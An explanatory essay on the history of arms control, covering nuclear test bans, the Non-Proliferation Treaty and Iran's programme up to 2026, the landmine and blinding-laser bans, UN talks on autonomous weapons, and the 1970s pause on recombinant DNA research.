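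The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union settled for a ban they could verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but permits them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country.

Fallout declined steeply. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the world's average annual dose from it peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of natural background radiation, and had dropped to about 0.005 by 2000. But testing continued underground, and more than two-thirds of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history came after the treaty. The superpowers had given up tests they could replace with underground ones, much as Downs and colleagues would predict.

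France and China refused to join the treaty because both were still developing their first weapons and saw it as an attempt to stop them. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Together they carried out more than 60 of these tests after 1963, but they made up well under a tenth of the total yield of all atmospheric tests. The ban succeeded in reducing fallout without two of the five nuclear powers because the two that had caused most of it were members. Holdouts like these could defeat a ban meant to prevent a single catastrophic event.

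In 1996, after the Cold War, governments agreed to ban all nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Detection was no longer the main obstacle. The treaty's global network of seismic, sound and radiation sensors picked up North Korea's first test in 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton. Yet the treaty is still not in force, because it requires ratification by all 44 states that had nuclear reactors or research programmes when it was drafted. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents doubted that the country could detect every small test or maintain its weapons without testing.

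The 44-state rule was meant to ensure that no important country stayed outside the treaty, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. States have mostly behaved as if the ban applied anyway. From 1999 to the end of 2025, only North Korea is known to have carried out nuclear explosions. No treaty in force requires this restraint, and in October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American testing to start again "on an equal basis" with other countries.

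### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. Five count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give the weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

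The inspections, which the treaty calls safeguards, resemble a financial audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers, install cameras and check that the records match what they find. They are looking for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. The IAEA sets this quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors visit often enough to notice a loss before anyone could turn the missing material into a weapon.

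Inspections of the sites a state declares can miss a secret weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large one, partly at sites next to buildings they had been visiting for years. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. More than 140 states have since brought it into force.

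The promise of peaceful technology creates a harder problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that percentage. Most of the effort comes at the beginning, when the plant must remove a very large amount of unwanted material. The standard formula for enrichment work, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, gives the following shares of the effort.

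| Enrichment level | Typical significance | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Power station fuel, and Iran's limit under the 2015 nuclear deal | 64% |
| 20% | Fuel for some research reactors | 90% |
| 60% | Iran's highest declared level | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel and a working enrichment plant has therefore done nearly two-thirds of the work without breaking any rule. The treaty bans the weapon but allows members to come close to building one. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes a similar trade-off in Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian reactors. The programme probably accelerated proliferation, but it also produced many of the institutions that now restrain proliferation.

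India exposed another gap in 1974, when it exploded a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree on a list of nuclear goods and on conditions for selling them. Since 1992 they have normally refused sales to any country, other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, that does not put all its nuclear sites under safeguards. The group has no treaty and no inspectors. It works only if every significant supplier applies the same rules, because a buyer refused by one could otherwise buy from another. In the 1980s and 1990s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan evaded these controls by using middlemen and workshops in several countries to sell enrichment technology to Iran,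 Libya and North Korea.

In 2008, the suppliers also exempted India from their requirement for full safeguards, although it had tested five more devices in 1998. The United States urged the exemption because it wanted India as a partner against China. Other countries could reasonably conclude that a holdout would eventually be forgiven if it was important enough.

### Why nine states and not twenty-five

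In 1963 President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s, as Vermeer quotes him, "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons." Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and one, South Africa, dismantled its six bombs around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Kennedy was warning of a danger he wanted to prevent, so the gap between his figure and today's nine nuclear-armed states doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. The gap could reflect pressure from the superpowers, a lack of interest in the bomb, or both.

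Coe and Vaynman argue for the role of pressure in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They see the treaty more as a cartel-like arrangement between the superpowers than as a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The United States would have gained something from a West German bomb, but the Soviet Union would have strongly objected, and the reverse was true of Soviet allies. Each superpower did better if both restrained their allies, and they could then jointly pressure countries outside either bloc.

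In 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet government told the Americans, who confirmed it with their own satellites. The United States, France and others then pressed South Africa to call off the test. South Africa did, but it later built nuclear bombs without testing them.

Allies were easier to pressure because they depended on American protection. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gerzhoy concluded that the threat of losing that protection made West Germany give up its nuclear ambitions. Such a threat works only if the ally is too weak to defend itself and has no other protector. It must also come with a believable promise of continued protection if the ally complies, since an ally that expects to be abandoned anyway has a strong reason to build a bomb.

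South Korea and Taiwan met these conditions. After the United States withdrew an army division from South Korea in 1971, President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, including military support, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. Taiwan had started its own programme after China's first test in 1964. The United States forced it to stop extracting plutonium in the 1970s. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to America, and the United States then forced Taiwan to shut down the reactor that could have supplied a weapons programme.

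Other scholars think pressure gets too much credit. John Mueller, in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), argues that most governments considered the bomb expensive and of little practical use. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), argues that the decision to build one is so drastic that only leaders with a rare mixture of fear and national pride will make it. If they are right, the NPT mostly recorded choices that states had already made.

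The history supports part of this view. Counts differ, but only about 30 states have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) probably made little difference to the other 160 or so. The 20 or so that explored them and stopped are a better test. Some, like Switzerland, mostly lost interest, but South Korea and Taiwan did not, and West Germany accepted the NPT reluctantly. Pressure that succeeds early also leaves few traces, because the programme never starts. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Countries that depended on American trade and aid expected to be punished and mostly didn't try to get nuclear weapons, so the states that the United States did punish were the ones least likely to give in.

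The two explanations also work together. Under the inequality from the first section, a small penalty is enough to deter a state that would gain little from cheating. Most governments were only mildly interested in the bomb, or their interest depended on what their neighbours did, so inspections and a threat to their alliances were enough to deter them. These measures have a much worse record against the handful of governments that badly wanted a bomb.

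### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Three of the nine nuclear states, Israel, India and Pakistan, never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building weapons. Israel had a bomb by the late 1960s and has never admitted it. American inspectors visited its reactor at Dimona several times in that decade without finding the weapons work, and in 1969 President Nixon agreed not to press the matter as long as Israel kept quiet about it. India called the treaty discriminatory because it allowed five countries, including India's rival China, to have nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. Pakistan followed India in staying out of the treaty and building weapons.

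The penalties these states did face gave way to other priorities. The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s, so it kept sending aid while the Pakistani programme advanced. It imposed sanctions on both India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests, but lifted most of them within months of the September 2001 attacks, when it needed Pakistan's help again. A coalition has many aims, and a holdout that helps with one of them can often escape punishment for building nuclear weapons.

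North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Samples from the first inspections, in 1992, showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It announced that it was leaving the treaty, suspended that decision a day before it took effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty, which no other member has left, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

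The inspectors had caught North Korea early enough, but the response failed. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and for years it kept UN sanctions weak and enforced them loosely. North Korea could also leave the treaty with equipment and knowledge it had acquired as a member. Even a poor country can build a bomb if it is willing to accept decades of isolation and nobody dares to attack it.

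### Iran and the use of force

Iran has remained in the treaty, so it is the main test of what a coalition can do to a member it suspects. In 2002 an exile group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and over the next four years Russia and China voted with the Western powers for a series of sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67%, keep only a small stockpile and accept more intrusive inspections, in exchange for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to these limits. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year.

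By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms per bomb, if Iran chose to enrich it further and build them. Iran says it has never sought a weapon. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites.

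Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined in nine days later. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to inspectors. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes set the programme back one to two years. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026), Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a key reason for the war, but the interim deal in June left the nuclear programme for later talks. American officials said the deal would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a temporary waiver of sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial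 deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Fighting resumed in September.

The clearest drawback of the attacks is that nobody outside Iran now knows where the uranium is. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. In June 2026 the IAEA said it could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile (Stephanie Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*). In its November report, the agency went further, saying it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of a weapons programme (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

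For example, inspectors have never seen the new enrichment facility that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, and Reuters reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the facility is. The November report also noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran probably stores its most enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that the agency fears Iran is moving some of this uranium to the new facility.

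Ray Takeyh, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, argues that the attacks will delay an Iranian bomb without preventing one. He expects Iran to replace its large underground plants with many small workshops that are easier to hide, and he thinks its leaders have learned that "those who have the bomb do not get bombed." The second claim is uncertain because the leaders' private discussions are unknown, but they are unlikely to have missed the comparison with North Korea. Libya offers a similar comparison. It gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government.

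Supporters of force can answer that inspections and sanctions had left Iran a few weeks of enrichment away from material for a bomb, and that delay is valuable if the attackers can repeat the strikes or the government changes in the meantime. Earlier strikes give some support to both sides. Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. But when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein responded with a larger and better hidden programme, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found from Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). That programme ended only after the defeat of Iraq's army in 1991 and years of inspections with the right to go anywhere. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed, so using force on suspicion alone can also be a grave mistake.

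The inequality from the first section helps explain these mixed results. An attack raises the penalty, S, which should make cheating less attractive, but it can also raise the gain, G, by convincing the government that only a bomb will keep it safe. In the first section's starting case, the chance of discovery had to exceed one in three to deter cheating. If an attack raises the gain proportionally more than the penalty, that threshold rises, for example to two in five. Meanwhile, the actual chance of discovery falls because the inspectors are gone. Force therefore works best against a single large target that the victim can't easily rebuild, like the Syrian reactor, and much less well against knowledge and a few hundred kilograms of uranium that fit into a small number of containers.

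Iran also no longer faces the united opposition it did in 2006. In September 2026 the IAEA's board again reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3, but this time Russia and China voted against (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Either country can veto any new penalty there. UN sanctions returned in 2025 under a clause of the old nuclear deal that ruled out a veto, but Russia and China reject them as invalid. Iran says it would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement. In November Trump said that the United States did not need such an agreement.

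### The treaty in 2026

The nuclear powers have partly kept their side of the 1968 bargain. World stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American agreements with Moscow. The last of these, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss the expiry in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed.

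Russia offered to keep to the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that would include China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has about 600 warheads, far fewer than Russia or the United States, and sees no reason to accept a cap before those two countries reduce their arsenals. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September. In November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

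The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main dispute was between the United States, which insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran, which objected to that sentence and to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, called the result "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional dispute and argues that future ones should not focus on such disputes.

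Viet's word is probably too strong for a missing document, since the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 and their obligations continue without one. A loss of confidence in American protection would do more damage, because that protection made allied governments willing to go without a bomb and gave the United States influence over them. In South Korea, which gave up its programme under American pressure half a century ago, polls now regularly find that about 70% of the public want the country to have its own nuclear weapons.

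## Landmines and autonomous weapons, where great powers stayed outside

The strongest states led the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1990s a group of smaller states, acting without them, banned anti-personnel landmines, and some governments and campaigners now want to do the same for autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone steps on it or comes close, whether a soldier or a child, and it can stay live for decades after a war, so most victims are civilians.

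### The Ottawa treaty

Governments first dealt with mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so each has a veto. In May 1996, after long talks, they agreed only on limits, such as a rule that metal detectors must be able to find the mines.

That October Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to a conference in Ottawa. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. Austria drafted the text. Canada, Norway, South Africa and a few others led the talks with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations. Only governments that had already endorsed a ban could take full part, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes,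 so no opponent could block the result.

At the last round of talks on the landmine treaty, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula and one for mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused because each exception would have invited more. President Clinton did not sign the treaty, but 122 governments signed it in December.

The treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though many have needed extensions for clearance. The treaty still allows anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by hand. It has no inspectorate. Members report on themselves every year, and the campaigners check the reports in an annual survey, *Landmine Monitor*.

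By mid-2025 the treaty had 166 members, which had destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas were outside it. *Landmine Monitor* estimated that non-members still held up to 50 million mines, about half of them held by Russia. The ban could still help civilians without covering these stocks, because many of the worst-mined countries, such as Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, had joined.

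*Landmine Monitor* recorded around 9,000 deaths and injuries in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The number passed 9,000 again in 2016, during the wars in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and elsewhere, and was 6,279 in 2024. These figures also include victims of unexploded shells and home-made mines. Armed groups laid large numbers of home-made mines in the 2010s, which no treaty among governments could have stopped. The end of several civil wars also contributed to the early decline. The treaty's contribution is probably clearest in the money and deadlines it brought to mine clearance, because cleared land stays safe whatever governments decide later.

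### Effects on states that never joined

The treaty also seems to have changed the behaviour of some holdouts. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly disappeared, partly because most of the customers had joined. The United States had stopped exporting them in 1992 and making them in 1997. After the 1991 Gulf War it is known to have used only one mine, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 President Obama limited their use to Korea.

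This restraint was real but easy to reverse. President Trump dropped Obama's limits in 2020, President Biden restored them in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a looser policy. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a scale that few countries have experienced. The stigma restrained the United States, which had good substitutes and was mostly fighting far from home, but it had little effect on Russia, which was fighting a long land war next door.

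### The withdrawals of 2025

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their armies needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland, which shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, followed in April. All five gave formal notice that summer. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They were the first countries to leave, and about 160 members remain. Finnish and Lithuanian officials said in July 2025 that their countries would start producing mines in 2026, for themselves and for Ukraine.

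Ukraine could not leave so easily, because a member at war when its six-month notice period runs out has to stay until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Several other members objected.

The dispute is partly about whether mines are useful. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross examined 26 conflicts and found that anti-personnel mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. But in 2023 dense Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive, and the anti-personnel mines in them made it more dangerous for engineers to clear the other mines. Norway also borders Russia but has chosen to stay in the treaty, so the Russian threat did not by itself determine whether a country left.

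Lithuania had already left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most weapons that scatter small bomblets. Many of these bomblets fail to explode and then act like mines. Norway led the negotiations outside the CCW, on the Ottawa model, and by the end of 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions. Lithuania's withdrawal took effect in March 2025. It had no cluster munitions, but its defence minister argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would do without. Nearby Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined.

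The danger from Russia raised G, the gain from having the weapon in the first section's inequality, while the penalty for leaving was mostly embarrassment. Poland and Finland had joined the mine treaty only in 2012, when an invasion seemed unlikely, and each destroyed about a million mines. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly still backed the treaty by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia cast the only vote against. Most governments evidently still support the ban, but most of them don't expect a Russian attack.

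### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s the American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs. Sweden and the ICRC argued for a ban. In September 1995 the Pentagon dropped its opposition, and in October the CCW's members agreed on a protocol that prohibits using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States cancelled its weapon the same month. China, Russia, the United States and more than 100 other states later joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used such a weapon in battle.

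The great powers accepted the ban on blinding lasers because they gave up little. They kept the lasers they wanted, including rangefinders, missile guidance and dazzlers, and the ban does not cover accidental blinding by these. No army had yet built its tactics around blinding the enemy, so few officers had a reason to defend the weapon. Soldiers also feared it, and a rival could easily have copied it. The protocol has no inspections and has probably not needed them. Its success is good evidence for acting early, but weaker evidence that this works when a weapon is valuable.

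### What the autonomous weapons proposal would ban

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A drone that searches an area and strikes whatever matches its target profile meets this definition, but one that a pilot steers by video does not, even if software helps the pilot spot a tank. A landmine comes close to meeting it, since its victim sets it off and no soldier decides whom it kills.

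Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly want a partial ban that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The version the ICRC proposed in 2021 would prohibit those whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict or explain, and those designed or used to attack people. A system that shoots down missiles, for example, would stay legal, but its users would have to restrict the types of target, limit where and for how long it operates, keep it away from civilians and be able to switch it off. Supporters call the goal "meaningful human control".

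Some governments favour a smaller first part, covering only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Attacking enemy soldiers is lawful, so that version might allow a drone that hunts infantry by itself. China proposed an even narrower category in a 2022 paper, which described unacceptable weapons as lethal, indiscriminate, impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would change very little.

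### Twelve years in Geneva

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a single text from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states were ready by September 2026 to negotiate on the basis of that text, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Automated Decision Research also counts 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding treaty.

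At the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, resolutions expressing concern about the weapons and urging the talks forward have passed easily.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

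The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. China abstained each time. Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also abstained in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The last four announced a few months later that they would leave the landmine treaty, and in both cases they were reluctant to limit weapons they might need against Russia. In October 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported another large majority.

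These votes are a poor measure of support for a ban. The 2025 resolution only encouraged the Geneva group to finish its text "with a view to future negotiations", so voting for it committed a government to almost nothing.

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their report by consensus, including a definition of the weapons and some basic principles. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Supporters of a treaty decided to build on it anyway. On 23 September Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines held a forum in New York with the ICRC and others, where speakers called for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in November. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*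 (2026) quotes Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, saying that the rules must also assure states that "restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests".

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November for a conference they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. JURIST reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons, and it blocked the agenda on the first day.

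Løvold's account describes how the wording weakened. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During the last night supporters gave up the word "protocol", which would have assured a binding result. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday they proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30.

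The members agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument by consensus, then decide whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that a diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Thöni has a point, because the group's mandate was about to expire and Russia could have ended the talks. But Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text in 2028.

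### Arguments for and against a treaty

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons doubt that software can do this reliably, for example when a soldier is trying to surrender. If it fails, it may be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer is responsible. Supporters also worry that cheap weapons that need no operators would let a small group kill on a large scale. They want to act before armies come to depend on these weapons, as governments did when they banned blinding lasers.

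That moment may be passing. The Swissinfo journalist Dorian Burkhalter reported that in August 2026 the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had used a weapon that attacks people with no human involvement. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones have struck targets independently, though so far in only a few instances.

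Military value is the biggest obstacle. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that autonomous guidance can raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Treaty supporters reply that the two-part proposal would leave most of this legal, because a pilot usually picks the target before the software takes over. They add that commanders don't want weapons they can't control. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq.

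The reply is persuasive for unpredictable weapons but much less so for the ban on attacking people, because infantry are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine. As jamming improves, each army will be tempted to let the software choose the target as well.

Critics also say that autonomy is a matter of degree, so no definition can draw a clear line. Suppose a pilot selects a truck, the drone loses sight of it behind a building, and the software then locks onto another truck. A human chose a target, but not the one the drone hit. The definition agreed in September 2026 partly answers this objection by giving governments a common description of what they are discussing, but they would still have to decide how much human involvement is enough. A person who approves a hundred targets an hour is formally in control but may be doing little more than pressing a button. The proposed ban on attacking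 people has an advantage because it depends mainly on what the weapon attacks, which is easier to judge than how much control a person had.

Checking compliance is harder still. Inspectors can count mines and watch them being destroyed, and people can dig up mines that have been laid. A legal drone may differ from an illegal one by a single software setting, which an army could change after an inspection, as Lamberth and Scharre warn. The wreckage may not show whether a person or software chose the target. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a partial remedy. Each army would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the operator's command, and deposit a short digital fingerprint of the record with an international body. If investigators later asked about a suspicious strike, they could check the record against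 the fingerprint to detect any changes. This could help a government prove its innocence, but a government that wanted to cheat could record a false command at the time of the attack.

The mine and laser bans have no inspectorate either, as treaty supporters point out, but the mine ban could rely on physical evidence and the laser ban on a lack of demand. Autonomous weapons offer armies a large gain with a small chance of discovery, and the inequality predicts that a ban will fail under those conditions.

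### Negotiating without the great powers

Some campaigners and former military officials now want a treaty process outside the CCW, like the one Canada arranged for landmines. States that favor a treaty could convene the process themselves or ask the General Assembly to do so, and either way Russia would lose its veto. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will have to take this route. Supporters of the CCW answer that a treaty without the main producers would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi have reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but no treaty binds either country to it.

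The landmine ban gives some reason to expect results even without those armies, since it ended most of the trade and made at least one great power more careful for a time. But mines are single-purpose products with few respectable buyers, so it was easy for companies to stop selling them. An autonomous weapon can be a commercial drone with ordinary chips and image-recognition software, and civilian demand for all of these will continue. A new treaty is also unlikely to include all the important middle powers. Turkey, which makes and exports armed drones, abstained in all three General Assembly votes.

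Another treaty negotiated without the great powers has achieved less than the mine ban. In 2017 a majority of the UN General Assembly's members adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. By October 2025 it had 74 parties, none of which had nuclear weapons, and it has not eliminated any warheads. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers would probably achieve more than the nuclear ban but less than the mine ban. It could keep its own members from building autonomous weapons that target people, and might make other governments more reluctant to admit using them. It is unlikely to restrain Russia or Ukraine while they are at war.

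## Human cloning and edited embryos, restrained by national laws

No worldwide treaty forbids cloning a person or starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, and no alliance penalises countries that permit either. Yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned person, and the only publicly known gene-edited children come from a single Chinese project. It is hard to tell how much national laws explain this, because few people have had a strong reason to want these techniques, whereas armies wanted mines and drones.

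### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments. The halt covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, while other genetic research continued.

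No government ordered the pause, and many scientists protested it. Still, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. That claim can only apply to open science, because the Soviet Union was then building up Biopreparat, partly to use the new genetics for weapons, and outsiders could not have checked whether its laboratories paused.

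The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists from around the world met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under strict rules. Riskier experiments would need tighter containment, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few would stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

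Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, attributes the success largely to the public's trust in the scientists who called for a halt, since they were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments. They also wanted to write the rules before someone else did. Researchers who warn against mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, have followed their example.

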